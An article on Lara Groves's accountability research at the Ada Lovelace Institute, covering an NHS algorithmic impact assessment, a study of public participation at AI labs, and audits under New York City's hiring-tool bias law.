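# Lara Groves: AI accountability researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute

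## Early career and impact assessment for NHS imaging data, to 2022

Lara Groves is a Senior Researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London and Brussels that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. She works on accountability, which covers how a hospital, a city or a member of the public can make the people who build an algorithmic system explain it, and what follows if the explanation is poor. By the early 2020s researchers and governments had proposed several tools for this, but few organisations had used them. Groves studies what happens when people try to use them. Her first major project, on access to medical images held by the National Health Service (NHS), came out in February 2022. Later projects dealt with public participation in AI companies and with a New York City law on hiring software.

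Groves has a master's degree in Democracy from University College London. Before joining the institute, she worked as a consultant on technology and internet policy and did research, public affairs and campaign work for think-tanks, political parties and advocacy groups, according to her profile at the Ada Lovelace Institute. A later profile, Aspen Digital's *Lara Groves*, still lists her as a Senior Researcher, and also as a member of a working group on AI for food security. Neither profile gives her earlier employers, her first degree or the date she joined the institute. Her political training shows in the 2022 report, which devotes far more pages to who gets to judge a system than to how to measure one.

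### The institute and its vocabulary

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, established the institute as an independent research and deliberative body, "deliberative" meaning that it brings members of the public together to discuss technology at length. *Imogen Parker*, the Centre for Science and Policy's profile of the Nuffield programme head who led the institute's development, lists the partners in that work: three learned societies (the British Academy, the Royal Society and the Royal Statistical Society), two funders (Omidyar Network and Wellcome), the Alan Turing Institute, and techUK, the British technology trade association.

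A recurring term in Groves's work is *algorithmic accountability*, the arrangements by which those who build or use an algorithmic system must explain it, answer for it and face consequences. The 2022 report uses a model from the study of government in which an "actor" owes an explanation to a "forum", which can ask questions, pass judgement and, if necessary, impose a sanction. A body that can only ask questions does not count as a forum in this sense, and much of the report's design follows from that.

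An *algorithmic impact assessment* (AIA) is a structured process for identifying a system's possible effects on people, usually before anyone uses it. An *algorithm audit* tests a system, or the organisation running it, against a stated risk, rule or standard. *AI assurance* covers both, along with red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and other ways of checking and communicating whether a system deserves trust. *Public participation* means involving the public in decisions about a system, from informing or consulting them to letting them decide. Groves's studies draw heavily on interviews. In a *semi-structured interview*, the researcher prepares questions but can freely ask others in response to the answers, and later sorts the transcripts into themes.

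### The proposed imaging platform

The NHS AI Lab, a programme that the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England set up in 2019, wanted to gather medical images from across the NHS in one database, where companies and researchers could train and test AI models on them. The National Medical Imaging Platform would hold chest X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans from a national population. It would extend the smaller National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, which dated from the early pandemic. The platform needed rules on who could use the images and on what terms. On 22 February 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute agreed with NHSX, the Lab's parent body, to study existing ways of assessing algorithms and to develop one that would suit the platform (*Memorandum of understanding (MoU) for algorithmic impact assessment project*, 2021).

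The outcome a year later was the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), subtitled "a case study in healthcare". Groves was the lead author, with substantive contributions from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three institute colleagues, Jenny Brennan, Aidan Peppin and Andrew Strait. Brennan, a Senior Researcher who had earlier done data engineering at Twitter, led the institute's work on ethics and accountability in practice until March 2023. Peppin, a qualitative social scientist, had come from the health charity Wellcome, according to a 2020 conference profile, MyData's *Aidan Peppin*. Raji was the lead author of *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which sets out a framework for companies to audit their own systems. The NHS design borrows from that framework.

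Groves and her co-authors reviewed the literature on impact assessments and audits, read the Lab's internal documents and held 20 expert interviews, including with NHS staff, clinicians and developers likely to apply for the images. An earlier version of the impact assessment asked each applicant to recruit patients and run its own public workshop, but developers said in interviews that they lacked the money and the reach. One, at a small company, asked of patients, "Why would they want to talk to us?" Another objection was that a company writing up criticism of its own product has a reason to soften it. The final version therefore has the Lab run the workshops.

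Twenty interviews are a reasonable basis for designing a process, but not for judging whether it works. Under the memorandum, NHSX and the Lab were also to help identify interviewees, and two members of the Lab's staff are among those thanked in the report for reviewing a draft or offering expertise. The report states that it is a case study of designing an assessment and that nobody had yet put a real application through the process.

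The impact assessment was an addition to existing checks on healthcare AI. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, sorts medical devices into risk classes, and data protection law requires an assessment of how a project handles personal data. The Ada Lovelace Institute report found that these checks gave the public little part in governing healthcare AI, concentrated on risks to the individual, and produced no standard public record. Two of its examples show problems that these checks can miss. In one study, models that read chest X-rays underdiagnosed patients from marginalised groups. In another, a scanning tool for diabetic eye disease in Thailand caused delays where clinics had poor lighting or an unstable internet connection. Neither problem concerns privacy, and the delays had little to do with the model itself.

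When Groves and her co-authors wrote, the only algorithmic impact assessment in regular use anywhere was Canada's. Civil servants there answered 60 questions about a system in an online questionnaire, and a weighted formula turned their answers into an impact score. The NHS design has no score and relies instead on a data access committee, which can refuse to hand over the images.

### The seven stages

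Suppose the applicant is an eight-person start-up that wants to train a classifier to spot early signs of lung cancer on chest CT scans.

**Reflexive exercise.** Before applying, the start-up's team examines its own practices, motives and beliefs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's user guide for applicants, *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), asks for a meeting of two to three hours and another hour or two of writing up. The team uses a template to work through the project's purpose, common ethical problems, scenarios and harms. It describes a best case (radiologists read scans faster and catch tumours earlier) and a worst case, and for the worst case it has to consider both a system that fails and one that works exactly as intended. The second scenario is more searching because a classifier that is usually right could lead radiologists to stop looking carefully, which no accuracy test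 on the model alone would reveal. The team then rates each harm by importance, urgency, difficulty and detectability, and says what it would do about it.

At the application filtering stage, an administrator checks that the template is complete, and committee members without a conflict of interest read it. They ask whether the team has done the exercise and written in plain language, and whether its answers reveal an unacceptable impact that would put patients or clinicians at severe risk. The last test fits poorly with the rest of the design, because a team that frankly records a grave danger can fail while a less frank team goes on to the workshop. The Lab worried about the number of applications and suggested sending only some applicants to the workshop. Groves and her co-authors advised against this, because choosing the risky projects in advance would require the knowledge that the workshop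 is meant to provide.

For the participatory workshop, the Lab recruits a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, chosen for variety in age, ethnic background, region, income and health. Eight to twelve of them meet the start-up for three hours. The developers explain the classifier in plain English for 20 minutes, then take questions for another 20. The panel then spends up to an hour discussing who might benefit and who might be harmed, and the developers speak only if the facilitator needs a fact from them. The panel groups the impacts and votes on which matter most. An independent "critical friend" helps with technical points, and a rapporteur takes notes for the committee. A panellist who lives two hours from the nearest scanner might ask who bears the burden of a false alarm, a question that eight engineers could easily overlook.

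In the synthesis stage, the start-up returns to its template, adds what it has heard and sets out how it will respond. Panel members have two to four weeks to comment on the plans. The start-up does not have to change the classifier at this stage, and the Ada Lovelace Institute concedes in its report that the discussion may change the document but not the product. Ideally, the institute wanted participants to have direct power over design decisions, which the workshop does not give them.

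The revised template and the rapporteur's account go to the committee that decides on data access, which compares them. If, for example, the panel spent half an hour on false alarms and the template has one line about them, the committee can demand more work or refuse access. Under its guidelines, members imagine explaining the start-up's plans to an affected patient and consider whether that person would find them reasonable. The committee decides by majority vote and has at least eleven members, from the social sciences, medicine, computer science, law, patient groups and the Lab.

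If the start-up gets the images, it has two weeks to add replies to the committee's concerns. The assessment then goes on a public website with the name of someone who will answer questions. Rejected applicants may publish theirs but need not. Interviewees had raised the possibility of legal liability, so as a compromise the committee could publish general, anonymised lessons from failed applications. This is understandable, but outsiders would see only the successful assessments in full and would learn least about the committee's threshold for approval.

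The start-up revises the document after two years, or sooner if the product changes substantially, for instance if the company starts selling the classifier for a different disease. This lets the team check its forecast against events. The committee can make revision a condition of keeping access. The process has no procedure for repairing harm after release, and leaves that to the MHRA's existing system for reporting medical device incidents.

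The process takes modest time from the start-up and rather more from the NHS. The report estimates recruitment at £3,000, administration at £2,000 to £4,000 and payments to the panel at £13,800 to £20,700 for a batch of five projects. The panel figure looks too high because it assumes that all 30 panellists attend all five workshops, but the design allows at most twelve at each. If twelve attend each workshop and only those twelve review that project's plans, the same hourly rates of £20 to £30 give roughly £6,200 to £9,400. Either way, the sum is small compared with the cost of developing a medical product, though the estimate leaves out the NHS coordinator's salary.

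### Open questions

The report closes with seven "operational questions" for anyone who wants to build an assessment of this kind elsewhere.

| Question | Answer for the imaging platform |
|---|---|
| How can it work without established assessors or standards? | An existing type of NHS committee does the assessing, and the template draws on NHS guidance. |
| What groundwork comes first? | The NHS documents the images: their origin, the level of patients' consent, the biases it has tested for. |
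| Who conducts the assessment? | Developers make the first attempt, so that they reflect; the committee reviews it, so that they answer to someone. |
| How can participation be meaningful? | Panellists receive payment, and developers must respond to them before the committee decides. |
| What document comes out, and where does it go? | One standard template per project, on one website, without sensitive technical detail. |
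| Who decides whether the impacts are acceptable? | The committee, by granting or refusing the data. |
| Who funds and evaluates trials? | The design leaves this open, but a trial should ask whether negative impacts actually fell. |

Five of the seven answers depend on the committee or on the NHS's control of the images. This dependence makes the design strong but limits where else it can be used. A developer fills in the template and listens to patients because the NHS controls images the developer wants. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system, or a company that trains a model on its own data, does not have to meet such conditions to get access. Groves and her co-authors expected the template and the workshop format to transfer to other fields, but said that the committee's role would not transfer to many of them. For companies with no outside body to oversee the process, they accepted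 self-assessment as a short-term necessity but warned that it removes most of the independence.

They also acknowledged that the committee could come under pressure to approve projects, because it sits inside the NHS, which wants the platform to succeed. It has no basis in statute, and a change in funding could end it. Only two of its eleven members represent patients. Committees of this type have mostly dealt with privacy, and this one would have to judge effects on society that its members may never have assessed. Scholars at the research institute Data & Society had argued that an impact assessment needs a source of legitimacy, such as a legal mandate. British law offered no such mandate, and the power to withhold data was the best available substitute.

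### The NHS trial and its outcome

Digital Health's *NHS in England to trial new approach to AI biases in healthcare* reported a trial on 8 February 2022. The government published its own announcement, *UK to pilot world-leading approach to improve ethical adoption of AI*, on the same day as the institute's report. It promised that the NHS would use the assessment in deciding access to both the COVID-19 chest database and the proposed platform. Brhmie Balaram, head of AI research and ethics at the Lab, said that developers would have to explore the legal, social and ethical implications of their systems to get NHS data.

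The announcement also said that the pilot would "eradicate biases in algorithms", a much stronger claim than any in the research behind the pilot. Groves and her co-authors described the evidence for impact assessments as mostly theoretical and told policymakers not to expect a finished tool. An assessment may reveal a bias, but removing it takes different data, a different model or a decision not to proceed.

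The trial ran "from spring 2022", according to the NHS AI Lab's *Embedding participatory approaches to AI ethics in healthcare*, a set of slides from October 2022. NHS England's web page for the programme, *The AI Ethics Initiative*, describes the trial as still in progress, gives the COVID-19 database as its example and reports no results. The NHS AI Lab's *NHS Lab AI Lab Ethics Initiative* has since marked the ethics programme as past and completed. The Lab ran from 2019 to 2024 with £143.5 million in funding, according to *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*.

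Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh led an independent evaluation of the NHS AI Lab as a whole between March and December 2024. The team reviewed 1,021 documents, and its scope included governance and ethics, according to *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* by Arden & GEM, the NHS support unit that supplied the health economics. Computer Weekly's *Edinburgh University evaluation of NHS AI Lab finds early promise* reports savings of more than £44 million from one diagnostic tool and uncertainty within the NHS about how to buy and use AI. The article's summary of the findings does not mention the impact assessment.

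The platform was still a proposal when the institute published its design in 2022. *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development*, a study for the Lab of imaging databases in other countries, advised the Lab to use the COVID-19 database to demonstrate benefits and win stable government funding, which suggests that money for the larger project was not yet secure. These accounts don't establish whether the platform opened to applicants, or whether any developer changed a model after spending three hours with the panel.

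## Public participation in commercial AI labs, 2022–2023

The NHS process gave developers a reason to listen to patients, because a committee could refuse them the images. No one has comparable power over a *commercial AI lab*, a company or part of one that develops AI research or products, so such labs involve the public only by choice. In early 2023 technology leaders were calling for more public input into systems such as ChatGPT, but outsiders had little evidence of what companies did to involve the public. Most research on participation in AI came from universities and civil society, and the few industry accounts came from the companies' own ethics teams. One of the rare public examples dated from 2018, when Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts gathered a citizens' jury of 25 to 29 people to discuss automated decisions. The project had no clear process for incorporating the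 jury's views into DeepMind's research.

In *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues tried to fill the gap by asking the people who would do this work. They presented the paper in June 2023 at an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In December the institute published a longer version for policymakers, also called *Going public*, with Groves as the named author and substantive input from five colleagues.

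### Twelve interviews

The team sent 47 direct invitations and posted two appeals on "responsible tech" message boards. Twelve people declined, a couple of them citing burnout, and most of the others never took part. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves led 12 semi-structured interviews of an hour each, with support from Peppin and Brennan. Nine were with practitioners at companies ranging from start-ups to large firms, and three were with outside experts from universities and a non-profit. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, during the interview period.

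Groves then coded the transcripts, attaching short labels such as "profit motive" or "relationship building" to what people had said. She began with 71 codes, merged or dropped some to reach 56, and grouped these into six themes: internal company factors, commercial factors, industry-wide factors, social and moral factors, the purposes of participation, and its methods. She looked for implied beliefs as well as explicit statements, so the themes depend a good deal on her own judgement.

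### Arnstein's ladder

Groves and colleagues used Sherry Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), a scheme from urban planning, to compare the methods that interviewees named. The ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens get, with "manipulation" at the bottom, consultation and partnership in the middle, and "citizen control" at the top. Arnstein grouped the rungs into three bands, which she called non-participation, tokenism and citizen power.

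Groves and her co-authors put surveys in the lowest band, user testing and crowdsourcing in the middle one, and citizens' juries and cooperatives in the highest. A company that surveys a thousand customers learns from them but doesn't have to act on their answers, whereas the members of a cooperative can vote to abandon the product.

Sorting by method is imprecise, however. A citizens' jury belongs near the top only if somebody has to act on its verdict, and DeepMind did not have to. Groves and her co-authors also put impact assessments in the highest band, although the workshop in their own NHS design gave patients no direct power over the product.

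### What the interviewees described

Most interviewees gave social benefit as the main reason for participation, which they said could bring in marginalised groups, share out power, or meet a company's obligation to the people its technology affects. Most also saw a business case, since a company that listens may build something more people want to buy. Several expected only the business case to persuade shareholders, and staff at larger companies described having to present work on bias and fairness as a source of revenue.

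The practitioners had no shared understanding of methods for public participation. Between them they named 19, but mostly ones they had heard of and not used. Two wondered whether releasing a model as open source might count. They most often cited consultation, generally with experts in fields such as law, education or health, and often late in development. In Groves's December report, one practitioner said that these experts sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company owns whatever it produces with them.

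Participation takes time and money, which was an obstacle at every lab. Product teams had deadlines, and many practitioners had no training in social science or experience with community groups. One practitioner would have spent much more time on public engagement if the company had not had to do serious work on its language model's truthfulness.

Participation work was also scattered among individuals, or "atomised" in the paper's term. People took it up when a particular design problem arose, and often nobody knew whose job it was. An ethics or policy team might see the need, but a research team would have to act on the results. People who pushed for participation got little recognition and had no time to find colleagues who had tried it before.

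Many interviewees worried about exploiting the people they invited to participate. Two used the term *participation washing*, which Mona Sloane and colleagues introduced in 2020 for participation that extracts work or approval from people while leaving the decisions, and often the rewards, with the organiser. An employee of a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and described colleagues treating a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair. Such worries did not always lead to better practice, and some practitioners considered whether it would be better to do nothing.

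Companies also had little reason to publish what they tried. Details of a method might count as intellectual property, and an imperfect project could attract more criticism than no project. One interviewee remarked that AI companies watch and copy each other. Secrecy therefore does more harm, because rivals can't imitate trials that are kept private.

### Systems without a fixed use

The final obstacle concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which other companies build into their own products. The argument is that members of the public need to know where a system will be used in order to contribute. A patient who hears that a classifier will read chest scans in hospitals can ask about false alarms, because the setting is familiar. A language model, by contrast, may end up tutoring children or sorting job applications, and often another company makes that choice after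 the lab has finished its part. By the time the uses are known, another company is building the product, so the lab can consult people only before then.

That leaves the lab to ask about AI in general, and the answers give engineers little to act on. One interviewee recalled a high-level session on the benefits and harms of AI models that lacked focus and that the company did not find useful. Meanwhile, the case for asking the public gets stronger because these models affect more people, including those who posted pictures online years ago without imagining that a company would train a model on them.

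Only five interviewees raised these difficulties. Three mentioned missing context, and two the challenge of explaining fast-moving technology to non-specialists. The argument shows only that people will struggle to forecast the effects of a general-purpose model. They could still judge whether a company should train on their photographs, or how a chatbot should answer a political question. Groves's December report is inconsistent, calling for more research in its executive summary but stating without qualification in a later list of findings that participation methods are "not well-suited for foundation models", another name for general-purpose models.

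### Was participation really rare?

Groves and colleagues inferred that labs made little use of public participation. Their sample leaned towards people who cared about the subject, and even these people could name hardly any projects, so few probably existed.

This is a reasonable inference, but it assumes that interviewees knew about such projects and were willing to discuss them. Workers at large technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements, several interviewees were reluctant to give details, and three declined to be quoted. The finding that the work was scattered also weakens the inference, since an employee in one team could easily miss a project in another. About half of the quotations in the June paper, including most of the harshest, come from one person at a large company. The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but much weaker evidence of how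 common they are.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) later reached a similar result in a larger study, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They surveyed 130 AI practitioners anonymously and interviewed ten of them. They asked most questions about one specific system that each person had worked on, to avoid collecting opinions about best practice. Only 4% had involved the general public, though 28% said their system affected it. For affected people who were not users, the figures were 11% and 32%. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with users or other affected people. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", much like the complaint Groves had heard.

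Kallina and colleagues didn't survey every major lab either. They recruited 99 of their 130 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 4% of 130 is about five people. But they asked about actual projects, so the evidence that public participation is rare no longer depends on the twelve people who agreed to talk. Their results also qualify the earlier study. Practitioners had involved typical end users (58%) much more often than outside experts (23%). Commercial motives clearly came first, with 58% wanting to understand stakeholders' needs and 11% wanting to give some control to the people affected. The idealism that Groves encountered was probably due partly to who agreed to take part.

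### Requests to executives and regulators

The June paper recommends that industry executives connect staff at different companies who are interested in participation, fund trials "in the open" and publish the lessons, and challenge the belief that participation works against a technology company's business model. It also calls for governments and regulators to create incentives through regulation, provide funding, and help with evaluation. Two interviewees suggested patient involvement in the American approval process for medical devices as a precedent.

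Groves was more cautious in her December report. She made no firm policy recommendations, explaining that the interviews had not pointed to a clear course of action. She did suggest options, such as setting a minimum level of public participation for AI systems that governments buy. She also proposed opening existing practices like red teaming to people without technical skills, and insisted that industry should not lead the writing of standards for participation.

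### Public-input exercises since 2023

Labs have done considerably more in public since the interviews. In October 2023 Anthropic published the results of an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which about 1,000 Americans helped write a "constitution", a set of principles for training a language model. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the resulting document overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written, and it emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. Anthropic trained one small research model on each document. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested.

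*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the academic account of the experiment, starts from the view that developers should not be the only ones to decide how a model behaves. The organisers still made many decisions themselves. They admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because others had been confused in pilot runs. They also removed statements they considered irrelevant or infeasible, merged similar ones, and rewrote the rest in a form suitable for training.

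OpenAI's exercise was more closely tied to its products. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement with the participants. That figure should be treated with some caution because the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted the document. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

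Meta has run a series of "Community Forums" with Stanford University. A 2025 forum on AI agents involved Microsoft, Oracle and other companies and had 503 participants from the United States and India, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Another, in November 2025, covered AI wearables, including smart glasses, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results.

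These projects weaken two of the 2023 findings. Companies evidently now see some reason to publish, since Anthropic released its data and code and OpenAI released its dataset. The organisers also found ways to consult people about general-purpose technology, though only by asking narrower questions about how a chatbot should answer or where people should be able to wear smart glasses. *Constraining Participation* (2024) objects that such exercises confine people to the outputs of particular models and leave them out of earlier stages of development.

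Participants have not gained decision-making power. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) offer a more exact test than Arnstein's ladder by grading what the company must do with the result. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 the public's views inform the company, which can do what it likes with them. At level 2 the public's decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance, and from level 3 it is binding. Ovadya and colleagues favour such exercises, and two of them work at Meta, yet they place both Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums at level 1. OpenAI's exercise appears to belong there too, since OpenAI's reviewers chose which changes to accept. Level 1 exercises can still have effects. Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

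The influence may not last, either. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for its Claude models. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, objects in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that it neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor uses its lessons. Abiri treats the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, which goes a little far, because people who left a principle off their list may still accept it. The complaint about process is stronger, since Anthropic names two sources of feedback on the draft in its announcement, outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Practitioners had told Groves in 2022 that when their companies consulted anyone, they usually consulted experts.

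## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, 2023–2024

In 2023 Jenny Brennan, Groves, Elliot Jones and Andrew Strait wrote *AI assurance?*, an Ada Lovelace Institute report on assessing and mitigating risks across an AI system's lifecycle. The institute later cited the report's observation that auditors lacked standard tests for algorithmic bias in different settings.

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which set a bias test for hiring software and required employers to publish the results. It was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial machine-learning systems. Groves studied it with Strait and three researchers in the United States: Jacob Metcalf and Briana Vecchione of Data & Society, and Alayna Kennedy, an independent researcher. The project aimed to find lessons for other governments with similar plans, according to the Ada Lovelace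 Institute's project page, *Working it out*. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits.

### Whom the law binds

Council Member Laurie Cumbo, listed first among the 18 sponsors of New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, wanted to curb unjust hiring practices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then wrote the detailed rules, which it finalized in April 2023 after several drafts and delays.

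The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, including remote jobs that report to a city office. It places no duties on the vendor that built the tool. Employers must have the tool tested by an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use it. Candidates can ask for another kind of assessment, but employers have to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The text leaves open whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

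The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the department's rules, an output substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

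Suppose two banks lease the same program for ranking CVs. One gives the ranking 50% of the weight in deciding whom to interview, and no other criterion more than 25%. The other gives the ranking 30% and a recruiter's reading of the CV 40%. Only the first bank needs an audit, and applicants cannot see the weights.

### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants who advance, and then an impact ratio:

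impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 200 women (30%) and 100 of 250 men (40%), the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that score applicants without selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

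American employers customarily compare the ratio with 0.8, following the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. A ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny, but neither a lower nor a higher ratio settles whether an employer discriminated illegally. The ratio also does not account for sample size. If an employer selects six of 20 women and 10 of 25 men, the ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.875.

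Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.75, or even 0.3, has met its audit duty once it posts the figure, and the law does not require it to fix or withdraw the tool. The drafters expected that publishing the results would lead applicants to avoid biased employers, who would then demand better tools from vendors.

### Interviews with auditors

Groves and her co-authors sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. They found people through published audits, their own contacts and recommendations from interviewees. Groves conducted most of the interviews. Four of the authors coded the transcripts and reduced 102 codes to 16, and two authors then recoded each interview with the shorter list. The themes therefore depend less on one person's judgement than those in the earlier study of AI labs, which Groves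 coded alone. The interviews also supplied the evidence for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a discussion paper for policymakers with Groves as lead author.

Most interviewees worked for companies that sold audits or related services. The listed participants include no employers that had bought an audit, nobody from the city department and no jobseekers, so the evidence on employers' motives is second-hand. The researchers had also taken a position before they began, as some of them had commented on the draft rules. The public record includes Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

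### Lobbying over scope

Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments on the draft rules from January 2023. Vendors and hiring platforms generally thought the law too broad, and one platform wanted to let an internal team do the audit. Civil society groups wanted to delete the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but the test stayed in the rules. Interviewees who knew the drafting history said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. One called it a huge loophole, since an employer can say that "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something". Under the rules, a human click does not exempt a tool, but no one outside the company checks whether its tool is exempt.

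The two publications disagree about why vendors have no duties. *Auditing Work* attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, because few vendors are likely to be based there. *Code & conduct* attributes it to lobbying. Both may have contributed. The difference matters to other lawmakers because a national government could bind vendors more easily than a city can, but would face the same lobbyists.

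### Who counts as an auditor?

The interviewees provided four kinds of service. Some prepared a client's data and records for an audit that others carried out. Some did the calculation and wrote the report. Others also advised the client on reducing bias, and a few certified that an audit had been done properly. Several firms combined these roles.

The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but requires no qualifications or accreditation. Interviewees disagreed about what else independence requires. One who did preparatory work would not call themselves an auditor, saying that an auditor should grade a system and give no advice. Another said that working closely with clients on their data had improved the audits. Two noted that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had another department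 of their own company do the audit and called it independent.

The institute's own terms show the same uncertainty. *Code & conduct* defines a second-party audit as one that a company commissions from a separate organisation, which describes nearly every audit under Local Law 144. The project page also calls the auditors "second party", yet both publications treat the law as a third-party regime. An auditor who depends on the employer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the auditor owns no shares in the company.

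### Missing data

Auditors could calculate the ratio easily, but they often had trouble getting the data. Vendors held much of it, and the law did not require them to share it. Some of their contracts with employers also contained non-disclosure agreements. One interviewee described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor".

Many employers had no record of applicants' sex or ethnicity, and some told auditors that they therefore could not be biased. One company assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Auditors also reported guessing ethnicity or sex from names, which the rules forbid. One interviewee said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A correctly calculated ratio can therefore reveal little about how the tool treats applicants.

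### The "first pancake"

Most of the auditors liked the spirit of the law, and some reported benefits. The law gave them one standard calculation, which several found helpful even though they disputed the details. Clients began to document their AI systems and talk about responsible use, and some employees learned they could have a say in it. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which is "always pretty awful in the pan" but makes the later ones better.

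This is a fair defence of trying the law, and the later studies of it could not exist without that attempt, but it is weaker evidence that the law succeeded. The people who reported these changes also sold responsible AI consultancy, which two of them found more lucrative than the audits, and none of the benefits they reported was a fairer hiring decision.

### Ten recommendations

The conference paper *Auditing Work* makes four recommendations to lawmakers and *Code & conduct* makes six. The numbers differ because *Auditing Work* puts definitions, metrics and enforcement under one heading.

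| Subject | *Auditing Work* | Added in *Code & conduct* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of audits | Hold vendors accountable too; keep all audits in one public repository | Publish plain-language results and let people challenge them |
| Definitions | Word them to favour the people whom the tools affect | Consider seats for workers and unions on the body that sets the scope |
| Metrics | Fit them to local law, since the four-fifths rule is American | Use citizen review boards for risks that no number captures |
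| Auditors | Write standards of practice and create an oversight body | List accredited auditors on a public register |
| Data | Guarantee access and protect auditors from legal threats | Help employers without demographic records, for example through secure data stores at vendors |
| Enforcement | Enforce the law and give regulators the capacity to do so | Make passing an audit a condition of selling the tool |

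The condition of sale is the most ambitious of these proposals. It would let regulators withhold something the developer wants, as the NHS committee could with medical images. *Code & conduct* takes the model from American regulation of drugs and medical devices. The interviews support it only indirectly, by showing that publicity alone did little. Somebody would also still have to choose a pass mark. *Auditing Work* also suggests using impact assessments alongside audits, since an audit of selection rates doesn't assess whether an employer should use the tool at all.

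### Why so few audits?

Before the interviews, Groves and colleagues searched for audits and found 19. Employers had posted 14 of them, and vendors outside the law's scope had posted the other five. *Code & conduct* compares about 20 published audits with some 200,000 employers in the city and infers that compliance is very low. The comparison overstates what is known, because a shop with four staff probably has no ranking software. Surveys suggest that such tools are common, but nobody has counted how many employers use one that falls under the law.

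For *Null Compliance*, a companion study by Wright, Muenster, Metcalf, Vecchione and others, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The sample consisted mainly of employers of Cornell graduates and large internship providers, but it also included employers the researchers already knew had posted audits. The share with audit reports, about 5%, is therefore not an estimate for the city and may well be higher than the citywide rate.

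An employer with no visible audit might be breaking the law, but it might also use no such tool or consider its tool out of scope. It might not have heard of the law, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the report somewhere hard to find. Some employers had commissioned an audit and then decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They can count the employers that evidently comply, but cannot tell which of the others are violating the law. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

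The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. That may not mean the tools were fair, because auditors had told Groves and her co-authors that some clients paid for an audit and kept it private. "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight", said one interviewee in *Code & conduct*. The law gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to hide them, because Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

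### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of position. Their count is well above the one in *Auditing Work*, but it covers a longer period. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires an audit every year.

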